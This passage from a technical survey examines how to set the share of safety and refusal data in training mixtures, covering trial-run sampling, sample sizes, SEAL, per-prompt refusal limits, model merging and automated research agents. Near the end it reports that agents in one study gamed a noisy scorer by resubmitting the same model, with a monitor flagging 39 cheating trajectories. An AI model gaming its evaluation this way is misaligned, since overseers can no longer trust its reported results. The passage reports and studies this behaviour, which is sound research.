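$$\log\frac{h(n)}{1-h(n)} = 2\log n - 2\log 100$$

The log odds of refusal are linear in the logarithm of the count, so ordinary logistic regression could fit the curve with two parameters. Real data will not follow this line perfectly, and runs with no safety data need separate treatment because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Still, the example shows that a curve that looks abrupt on one scale may be easy to fit on another.

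Even the exponential law can approximately fit part of this curve. If harmful compliance were one minus the refusal rate, it would be 50% with 100 safety examples, 20% with 200 and 5.9% with 400. An exponential that matches the first value predicts 25% at 200 and 6.3% at 400. The choice of formula may therefore matter less than whether the trial runs cover the range where refusal changes.

### Where the trial runs fall

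Suppose a mixture has five domains, one of them safety, and the developer samples 64 mixtures uniformly from all possible ones. The chance that the safety share is below $x$ is $1-(1-x)^4$. For $x = 2\%$ this is 7.8%, so only about five of the 64 mixtures would have a share that low. The median share would be 16%.

The invented curve rises from 50% refusal at a 0.5% share (100 examples) to 94% at a 2% share (400 examples), so most of the useful variation occurs where there are hardly any runs. The table compares uniform sampling with log-spaced sampling, which draws safety shares from 0.1% to 20% and is as likely to pick one between 0.1% and 0.2% as one between 10% and 20%. The other domains divide the rest as before.

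| Safety share | Refusal in the invented example | Expected runs, uniform sampling | Expected runs, log-spaced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Below 20% | 0.6 | 11 |
| 0.25% to 2% | 20% to 94% | 4.3 | 25 |
| 2% to 10% | 94% to 99.75% | 17 | 19 |
| Above 10% | Above 99.75% | 42 | 8 |

Under uniform sampling, two-thirds of the runs would have almost the same refusal rate. The developer could still learn about mathematics or chat from them, but little about how much safety data the model needs. One test prompt in a run with a 0.5% share gives about as much information about where the curve crosses 50% as 100 prompts in a run with a 10% share.

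Log-spaced sampling still leaves 28 runs above 2%, where over-refusal often keeps rising. A developer who put every run in the steep part of the harmful-prompt curve would learn too little about over-refusal at higher shares. At low shares, a short run can have too few safety examples to be representative. In a run of 2,000 examples, a 0.1% share is two examples, and the result could depend on which two the developer picked.

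*MixAtlas* (2026), a method for mixing training data for models that handle images and text, samples mixtures more broadly than RegMix. It combines Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly across the range of each variable, with Dirichlet samples at several concentrations. Low concentrations produce mixtures in which most domains have tiny weights. With five domains and a concentration of 0.2 for each, about 27 of 64 runs would have a safety share below 2%. But 18 of those would be below 0.25%, leaving only nine in the steepest part of the invented curve. Sampling the safety share separately gives the developer more direct control over it.

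A developer does not know in advance where the steep part is, but could start with a few widely spaced runs, perhaps with shares of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 20%, and then put the remaining runs where either refusal rate changes most. *MixAtlas* uses uncertainty estimates for a similar purpose, although its targets are benchmark scores.

### How many prompts and training runs a comparison needs

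In the final rise in over-refusal in the Portuguese scan, refusals went from two to four out of 34 prompts (5.9% to 11.8%). The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are about 2% to 19% and 5% to 27%, respectively. If these were the true rates, a developer testing each mixture on a separate set of prompts would need about 360 prompts per mixture for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

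The calculation uses the standard formula for two proportions:

$$m \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.059$ and $p_2 = 0.118$, the bracket is 0.160 and the squared difference is 0.0035, which gives $m \approx 360$. Even the project's larger test, with 184 benign prompts, would detect a difference of this size only about half the time.

Testing both models on the same prompts can help. A paired test counts only the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers. If the same model refused every one of those prompts, about 130 prompts in total would be enough. The advantage shrinks when each model refuses prompts that the other answers, which can happen even if their refusal rates are equal. In the final evaluation in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the new model and a rival each refused 17 of the 184 benign prompts, with no prompt refused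 by both.

Testing on more prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs, such as the differences between the ALLaM runs with identical proportions. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points and the true over-refusal rate is 10%, one run tested on 184 prompts has a total standard error of about 4.6 points. Using 1,000 prompts lowers it only to 4.1, while averaging three training runs, each tested on the same 184 prompts, lowers it to about 3.2.

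These requirements are less strict for fitting a curve than for comparing two mixtures directly. A curve combines evidence from all the runs, so 64 noisy measurements can show a broad trend even if no two of them differ significantly, but they cannot reliably locate a shallow minimum. The mixture with the lowest measured rate will also tend to be one whose measured rate is below its true rate by chance, so a developer who chooses it needs to retest it with new training seeds and prompts.

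### Transfer across model sizes and families

Even for loss, the evidence is mixed on whether the best weights carry over from the proxy to the target, and good predictions on held-out mixtures do not show that they will. Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Domain2Vec*, mixed two text collections in steps of 20 percentage points and trained models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters. They ranked the mixtures by loss on 20 validation sets, and the rankings from the two model sizes had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. They conclude that the best mixture hardly depends on model size.

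*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reaches the opposite conclusion. Following Gu and colleagues, it treats training as dividing a limited capacity between domains and derives this law for a model of size $M$:

$$\hat L(w, M) = C + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{K_i}{\big(\sum_j t_{ij} w_j\big)^{\alpha_i} M^{\beta_i}}$$

Each of the $k$ terms stands for a hidden component of the data, such as factual recall or reasoning, and $t_{ij}$ is the proportion of component $i$ in data source $j$. If every $\beta_i$ were the same, model size would scale all the terms equally and the best weights would be the same at every size. In the paper's experiments, larger models benefited more from knowledge data, so the best share of knowledge data rose with size while the best shares of mathematics and code fell.

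The researchers tested the law on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They fitted it on models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, that mixture scored 0.532, compared with 0.514 for one optimized on small models and transferred directly. The best mixture from the other fitted laws scored 0.526, close enough to 0.532 that repeated runs might change the order.

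The two findings can both hold, because when mixtures are 20 percentage points apart, the best share can move by several points without changing the ranking. A shift of that size would hardly matter for web text but could matter a great deal for safety data, where many useful shares lie between 0.5% and 5%. High rank correlations across widely spaced mixtures are therefore weak evidence about the best safety share.

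The capacity-aware law would also need testing before anyone used it for safety data. Its derivation assumes that each hidden component's weight varies only mildly between mixtures. If one component mostly came from safety data, raising the safety share from 0.1% to 20% would multiply that component's weight by up to 200. The paper's five domains don't include safety, and none of its benchmarks measures refusal.

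Another part of the method may be more useful. To predict a benchmark score from a vector of validation losses $L$, it fits a logistic curve:

$$\text{accuracy} = C + \frac{A}{1+\exp(k^{\top}L + B)}$$

A curve like this can map a gradual change in loss to a sharp change in behavior. For refusal, a developer could fit one curve for over-refusal and another for harmful-prompt refusal. The inputs could include separate losses on the opening tokens of refusals and on helpful answers to borderline requests. Each saved checkpoint in a training run supplies losses and refusal rates, so collecting the data would take relatively few runs. The Tülu 3 reweighting is a reason for caution, because lower perplexity on safety data did not reliably bring a better safety score.

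The method also divides its budget between model sizes using an unusual "hourglass" plan, which runs the most mixtures on the smallest model and the largest one the budget allows, and fewer on those in between. This plan gave the lowest prediction error of the five tested. Including the largest model has an extra benefit for refusal, because a threshold that appears only at that size could not be detected in small proxies.

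Model size can change refusal even when the data stays the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight. Increasing the model from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe, reduced over-refusal by a relative 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%. These are the developer's own figures from an early version of its test, and reinforcement learning may behave differently from supervised fine-tuning. Still, the results suggest that a safety share tuned for acceptable over-refusal on a small model could be too low for a much larger one.

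In transfer between model families, the models also differ in pretraining, vocabulary and existing safety training. Shihab and colleagues tested a narrow form of this transfer by training small and large models on the same sequences of tasks and ranking the tasks by how much each model forgot. The correlation between rankings was 0.81 for Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and 0.89 for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Agreement was weaker for medical and legal tasks, where the larger model may have knowledge that the smaller one lacks.

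These correlations show that a small model can help identify which skills a larger one is likely to lose, but they do not show how much data would preserve those skills. The method partly avoids this problem by transferring the policy rather than fixed mixture weights. The policy adjusts the mixture every 50 steps using the larger model's validation losses. A developer who wants a fixed share of safety data cannot rely on this correction.

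A direct test would train a small and a large model from the same family on perhaps 12 mixtures, with log-spaced safety shares from 0.1% to 20%. With three seeds per mixture, this would take 72 runs. The test would compare how the mixtures rank on the two models, separately for over-refusal and harmful-prompt refusal. It would also measure how far the steep part of each curve of refusal rate against safety share shifts between the models. Repeating the test with a model from another family would show whether a proxy has to share the target's pretraining.

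## Searching with safety in the objective

Testing a mixture for refusal gives two rates, harmful-prompt refusal $H$ and over-refusal $B$, and the developer needs a rule for trading one against the other during the search. The developer can combine the rates into a weighted sum, or set a limit on one and optimize the other.

### Weighted sums and constraints

A simple weighted sum is $H - cB$, where $c$ is the number of points of harmful-prompt refusal that the developer would give up to lower over-refusal by one point. The developer could instead use a constraint and choose the mixture with the lowest over-refusal among those with at least 90% harmful-prompt refusal, which is how Zbib and colleagues chose their Arabic mixtures. Three invented operating points show how the two rules can select different mixtures.

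| Safety share | Over-refusal | Harmful-prompt refusal | Sum with $c = 0.5$ | Sum with $c = 1$ | Meets the 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 86% | 84 | 82 | No |
| 3% | 14% | 91% | 84 | 77 | Yes |
| 10% | 20% | 97% | 87 | 77 | Yes |

The constraint picks the 3% mixture, while the weighted sum picks the 10% mixture when $c$ is 0.5 and the 1% mixture when $c$ is 1. No value of $c$ makes the 3% mixture win, because the 1% mixture beats it whenever $c$ is above 0.5 and the 10% mixture beats it whenever $c$ is below 1. Neither mixture dominates it, but on a plot of $H$ against $B$ it lies below the straight line joining them, and a weighted sum can never select such a point.

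A weighted sum makes sense if the developer knows how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a fraction $q$ of requests are harmful, and one harmful answer is as bad as $k$ unnecessary refusals. If every failure to refuse a harmful request counts as a harmful answer, the average penalty per request is $qk(1-H) + (1-q)B$, which gives $c = (1-q)/(qk)$. With 1% harmful requests, $c$ is 1 when $k$ is 99 and 0.5 when $k$ is 198. A developer who can't say whether a harmful answer is 99 or 198 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal therefore can't use this method to choose between a 1% and a 10% safety share.

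A constraint avoids that question, but it makes the choice sensitive to noise near the threshold. On a test with 300 harmful prompts, a model whose true refusal rate is 91% will score below 90% about a quarter of the time. The developer could require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to clear the threshold, but a mixture would then need a measured refusal rate of about 93%. The developer would choose the 10% mixture because the 3% mixture would fail this test.

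Training methods that follow gradients need a single number to minimize, and a penalty can turn the constraint into one:

$$B + \alpha \max(0,\, 90 - H)^2$$

With rates in percent, the three mixtures score $4 + 16\alpha$, 14 and 20, so the 3% mixture has the lowest, and therefore best, score whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.625. Unlike the weighted sum, this penalty does not reward refusals beyond the threshold.

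### SEAL: a safety loss outside, fine-tuning inside

Both rules above need a trained model and a set of refusal tests for every mixture. Bilevel methods avoid most of that work by putting a safety loss in the outer problem and learning the data weights by gradient descent. *Safety at One Shot* used the idea to pick a single repair example. An earlier method from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applies it to a whole fine-tuning set:

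$$\min_{v}\; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\hat\theta(v)\big), \qquad \text{where } \hat\theta(v) \text{ minimizes } \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, L_i(\theta)$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight on fine-tuning example $i$, and $L_i$ is the model's loss on that example. The weights are a softmax over learned parameters, one per example. The inner problem is to train the model on the $N$ weighted examples. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the trained model's average loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ on a set of safe examples.

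Training the inner model to completion after every adjustment would take too long, so SEAL updates the model and the weights together. One copy trains on the safe examples and the weighted fine-tuning examples, while a second copy trains only on the fine-tuning examples. If the first copy has a higher loss than the second on a fine-tuning example, learning the safe data has probably made that example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. DoReMi does the opposite, giving more weight to domains with high excess loss. After several passes, the developer ranks the examples by weight, discards the lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tunes the original aligned model on the rest.

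The experiments use a version that needs less compute because it omits the second copy. This version counts the second copy's loss as zero, on the assumption that the copy could fit every example almost perfectly. This can change which examples lose weight. For example, a difficult mathematics answer might have a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.9 in the second, while a harmful reply with the same starting weight has losses of 0.9 and 0.2. The full method lowers the weight of the harmful reply faster, because its gap is 0.7 and the mathematics answer's is 0.1. The version without the second copy compares only 2.0 with 0.9, so it lowers the weight of the mathematics answer faster.

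For the main test, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges and kept the top 80%. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on the full set, so a 50% win rate means no difference. Each cell below gives two win rates, the first on harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test and the second on ordinary instructions.

| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Merlinite 7B |
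|---|---|---|
| Random 80% | 56.3 / 50.8 | 50.0 / 55.0 |
| Full set plus 2% to 3% safety examples | 64.5 / 54.2 | 62.9 / 53.6 |
| SEAL's top 80% | 69.3 / 53.9 | 61.5 / 55.8 |
| SEAL's top 80% plus safety examples | 77.3 / 53.9 | 64.9 / 53.8 |

Removing bad examples and adding safety examples worked better together than separately on harmful requests, especially for Llama. But a win rate measures how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses, so it can't be converted into a refusal rate. None of these tests measures over-refusal separately.

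The benefit of SEAL's ranking depended on how much data was kept. On Merlinite, training on a random 80% of the data raised the average safety win rate by 5.0 points over training on the full set. SEAL's selection of the same size raised it by 15.7 or 19.1 points, depending on which small model was used to train the selector. When only 20% of the data was kept, the random sample gained 15.2 points and SEAL gained 14.2 or 14.5. At that size, most of the improvement probably came from training less on a mixture that was one-fifth unsafe, regardless of which examples were kept.

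Choosing the data can also take as long as training on it. Training the selector took 14 hours with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and 20 hours with Phi-3-Mini, while fine-tuning Merlinite on all the data took 16 hours. A developer can reuse the ranking for other models instead of training the selector again. When the fine-tuning data was already harmless, SEAL had little to remove, and its average win rate was only 1.5 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning.

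SEAL weights individual examples within one dataset to determine which to discard, and does not set the share of safety data in the mixture. In the main test, the "safe" examples were ordinary instructions and answers held out from the same source. The outer loss therefore favored weights that kept the model good at ordinary answers, and improved behavior on harmful requests was a side effect.

### Separating selection from the safety weight

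In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) choose the fraction $p$ of candidate examples to keep separately from the weight $\rho$ on safety data in the final training run. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models to answer patients' questions.

SEAL's selector can concentrate its weight on a few examples. With Llama 3.1 on SEAL's own data, the top 5% of examples had 42% of the total weight. Many of the others had weights close to zero, which makes their order unreliable, and a developer who keeps 80% of the data has to set the cutoff among them. The first change to the selector adds a penalty to the outer objective that grows as the weights move away from uniform, which reduced the top 5%'s share to 13%.

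The training data came from about 100,000 online consultations, many with unsafe answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 45,000 answers to be more cautious. Clinicians checked 25,000 of these, which became the safe set for the outer loss. The other 20,000 went into the candidate pool with 5,000 original high-risk answers. The remaining 50,000 consultations served as general medical data and were not screened.

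With $p = 0.8$, each selection method discarded 5,000 candidates, the same as the number of high-risk answers. GPT-4 rated the responses to 466 patient questions, and the safe rate is the percentage it rated as refusals or suitably cautious.

| Candidates used for training | Llama 3.1 safe rate | Qwen3 safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 25,000 | 57.3% | 79.8% |
| Random 20,000 | 62.9% | 81.8% |
| SEAL's 20,000 | 64.7% | 82.6% |
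| The new selector's 20,000 | 69.3% | 85.6% |

The new selector's lead over SEAL is about 22 questions for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Each comparison uses one training seed, so either lead could be partly noise, though the new selector is ahead with both models. The test may also have been easier than a real one, because a selector could have separated low-risk from high-risk candidates by writing style. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the safe set and the low-risk candidates with the same prompt, while the high-risk answers kept their original wording.

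For the second experiment, Shi and colleagues combined the 25,000 checked answers with the 20,000 selected ones and called the result safety data. Each training example came from this set with probability $\rho$ and from the unscreened data otherwise. The total number of steps stayed the same, so $\rho$ is the share of safety data in a fixed amount of training. The Health Score in the table measures how well answers to medical questions meet criteria written by physicians.

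| $\rho$ | Llama 3.1: Health Score | Llama 3.1: safe rate | Qwen3: Health Score | Qwen3: safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 38.0% | 33.5 | 69.7% |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 42.7% | 33.9 | 71.9% |
| 0.5 | 21.3 | 55.6% | 34.2 | 78.5% |
| 0.75 | 20.1 | 64.2% | 33.2 | 82.6% |
| 1 | 19.8 | 74.7% | 33.0 | 86.3% |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 improved Llama's safe rate by 37 points, far more than any change of selector. The study held $p$, the fraction kept, at 0.8 throughout, so it does not show how $p$ affects either score or whether the best $\rho$ depends on $p$.

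The two selection rules disagree here as well. Maximizing the equally weighted sum of the Health Score and the safe rate gives $\rho = 1$ for both models. A developer who wanted the best Health Score with a safe rate of at least 60% would instead choose 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. The sum favors safety, whatever the developer's priorities, because the Health Score varies by less than two points while the safe rate varies by 17 or 37 points, depending on the model.

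These shares don't apply directly to refusal data, because the safety examples are careful answers to ordinary medical questions. Most of the trained models' safe responses were also cautious answers, with few outright refusals. This suggests little over-refusal, but the study didn't test for it separately. The selector's outer objective is the loss on safe answers, and it never used the safe rate or the Health Score, so it has the same weakness as other loss-based searches when the target is behavior.

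### Limits on refusal for each prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, put limits on refusal directly into supervised fine-tuning. Their method keeps the model close to a helpful reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ while bounding the probability of a refusal $y_r$ on each prompt:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta}\;\; & \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] && \text{on helpful data}\\
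\text{subject to}\;\; & \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U && \text{for every harmful prompt } x\\
& \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H && \text{for every safe prompt } x
\end{aligned}$$

If a limit applied to the average across prompts, a model could meet it by refusing easy prompts with near certainty while complying with hard ones. Instead, each training prompt has its own multiplier, a number that sets how strongly that prompt's limit affects the loss. The multiplier rises when the model violates the limit and falls towards zero when the model satisfies it with room to spare. This is similar to reweighting the data one prompt at a time during training. The developer chooses the two limits and the multipliers adjust to them, whereas a fixed safety share gives every safety example the same weight throughout.

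The method adds a squared penalty to the usual multipliers, similar to the one that fixed the 3% mixture. With neural networks the problem is nonconvex, so multipliers alone may not find the best solution that satisfies the limits. A relaxed version lets individual prompts exceed their limits but penalizes the excess, so that a few mislabeled or very difficult prompts don't distort the rest of training.

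For the safety experiment, Hounie and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction examples. They drew about 12,600 harmful prompts from three BeaverTails categories (violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations), held out 600 and paired the rest with standard refusals. The table shows refusal on the held-out prompts and the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on ordinary instructions.

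| Method | Harmful-prompt refusal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Limit on every prompt | 99.8% | 45.0% |
| Strictest limit on the average | 100.0% | 41.2% |
| Looser limit on the average | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| Relaxed limits, costly to exceed | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed limits, cheap to exceed | 21.0% | 49.9% |
| SafeDPO, highest-refusal setting | 74.7% | 15.7% |

At nearly the same refusal rate, limits on every prompt preserved more helpfulness than a limit on the average. They also reduced the worst failures. Among the 5% of test prompts with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with limits on every prompt and 0.31 with a limit on the average. The advantage is less clear at low refusal rates, where one limit on the average reached 39.7% refusal with a win rate of 49.6%.

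The formula limits over-refusal, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether the limit works, because the table of safety results has no refusal rate for safe prompts. The safe prompts in training are ordinary instructions, so the limit does not cover borderline requests such as those in XSTest, where over-refusal usually appears first. Adding borderline requests to the safe prompts would be a simple extension. The experiment detects refusals of harmful prompts by searching for a few opening phrases, which suits a model trained on standard refusals.

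In practice, the limits apply to the standard refusal's average log probability per token, for numerical stability. Like validation loss, this average can look good even when the refusal's first token is unlikely, but the measured refusal rates suggest this was not a problem here.

A model that satisfies every limit on its training prompts may still violate those limits on new prompts. When Hounie and colleagues used the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, the method changed the probabilities on training prompts but hardly changed them on held-out ones, so they switched to BeaverTails.

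### Merging models instead of training on each mixture

Merging offers a cheaper way to estimate the effect of many mixtures. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the same starting model on each domain, then averages their parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}(a) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_i$ is the model trained on domain $i$, and the merging weights $a_i$ sum to one. Six domains need six training runs. After that, each new set of weights requires only averaging the parameters and testing the result, so a developer could measure both refusal rates for a hundred merged models without more training. A search could then optimize a score computed from sampled responses instead of a loss.

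*Mix Data or Merge Models* (2024) compared merging models with mixing data as ways to combine safety and general-purpose training. The merged model is the final product there, whereas *MergeMix* (2026) uses merged models as stand-ins for trial runs and applies the best merging weights to the data mixture. *MergeMix* was tested on capability mixtures for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, so its results don't show whether merged models predict the refusal behavior of models trained on the mixture.

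There is a reason to expect trouble with refusal. If training changes the model only slightly, the change from a mixture is roughly the weighted sum of the changes from its domains, which is what merging computes. Larger changes can break this match. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$, general data with loss $\theta^2/2$, and refusal data with loss $9(\theta-1)^2/2$, so that moving away from the ideal value for refusals costs nine times as much. Training on 10% refusals minimizes

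$$0.9 \cdot \frac{\theta^2}{2} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{9(\theta-1)^2}{2}$$

and gives $\theta = 0.5$, halfway to the refusal specialist. Merging the two specialists with a 10% weight on refusals gives only 0.1. A developer who found that the best merge had a 50% weight on the refusal model and copied that number into the data mixture would use five times too much refusal data.

Real refusal data could behave like this, since small shares have large effects on refusal. Zbib and colleagues found that training on refusals alone quickly led to blanket refusal, so the refusal specialist would also be an extreme model. Before relying on merges, a developer could train models on five or six actual mixtures with different safety shares and check whether the corresponding merged models fall in the same order on both refusal rates. If the scales differed consistently, the developer could still use the merges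 by fitting a curve from merging weights to safety shares.

### When every configuration lies on one line

A search that takes less compute can't help much if every available mixture offers the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In a 2026 study of language-model agents, the training configurations fell along one line between the two, with an $R^2$ of 0.77, and none clearly improved both.

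If the points lie exactly on a straight line, a weighted sum almost always picks one of its ends. Suppose each extra point of over-refusal comes with 0.8 more points of harmful-prompt refusal. The best choice is then the mixture with the least over-refusal if $c$ is above 0.8, and the one with the most harmful-prompt refusal if $c$ is below 0.8. Picking a mixture in the middle requires a constraint. With either method, the best available trade-offs are still those on the line.

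The line may depend on the data, though. In the grid of refusals and borderline answers, adding borderline answers sharply reduced over-refusal and barely increased unsafe responses. Adding new kinds of examples can therefore improve a model's trade-off when changing the proportions of existing ones would not.

### Agents that search over whole training methods

A broader search can change the training method as well as the data. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 run this kind of search. The agents worked on each of ten failures separately, including compliance with jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The target models had roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

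Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a method, wrote the code, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result. The agents had the benchmark names but not the test questions, and could not use a stronger model to generate training data.

For each benchmark, the score is the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

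$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improves from 60% to 90% on a benchmark closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Closing 75% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. This discourages methods that improve one benchmark and neglect another.

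The same formula would be too strict for over-refusal. If the starting model refuses 5% of harmless requests, even a rise to 6% would make the overall score zero, however much safer the model became. It is better to set a limit on over-refusal, as the study does for general capability. The study disqualifies a method if the 95% confidence interval on a knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following test falls entirely below the starting model's interval.

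With 200 to 300 questions per test, that rule catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. With the chosen method, instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and all ten drops passed the rule. None of the three capability tests in these main experiments measures over-refusal. If one did, using 200 benign prompts, the same rule would let the over-refusal rate rise from 10% to about 19%.

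The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the starting model on a held-out benchmark, one the agents had never optimized for. From the top-scoring methods for each failure, the researchers picked the one that did best on this benchmark for further tests. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behavior and a judge scores the responses. The methods did better than the starting models in almost every comparison, and their gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

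The best score is the highest among roughly 150 methods, and because the measurements are noisy, it partly reflects luck. Some agents tried to exploit this noise by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trajectories (2.4%), 26 of which involved such resubmissions. The researchers excluded all 39. An automated mixture search could inflate its results in the same way if it tested one mixture repeatedly and kept the best score, so it should average repeated tests instead.

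The agents could build their own datasets and so change the data proportions. Their shared literature survey includes a recommendation to use a larger fraction of ordinary examples as an easy way to recover lost capability. But the main results compare whole methods that differ in objective, data and settings, so they don't show what the proportions contributed. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner restricted either the objective or the data in one run, the objective mattered more. Larger training sets did not improve scores. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the model's internal refusal direction, which no choice of mixture weights could reproduce.

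A further experiment allowed changes only to the training data. This time, the rules also rejected any dataset that made the model refuse more benign requests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten failures at once in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public data, and the checkpoint trained on it reached an alignment score of 65% on a Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, with its full alignment training, scored 72%.

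By comparison, Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, about 125 times as many examples. This gap overstates how little data alignment needs, because the early checkpoint had already had some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, and Tülu 3's pairs served much broader goals. The 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts, measured on the type of audit the agent was optimizing, and it covers only the ten failures. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.
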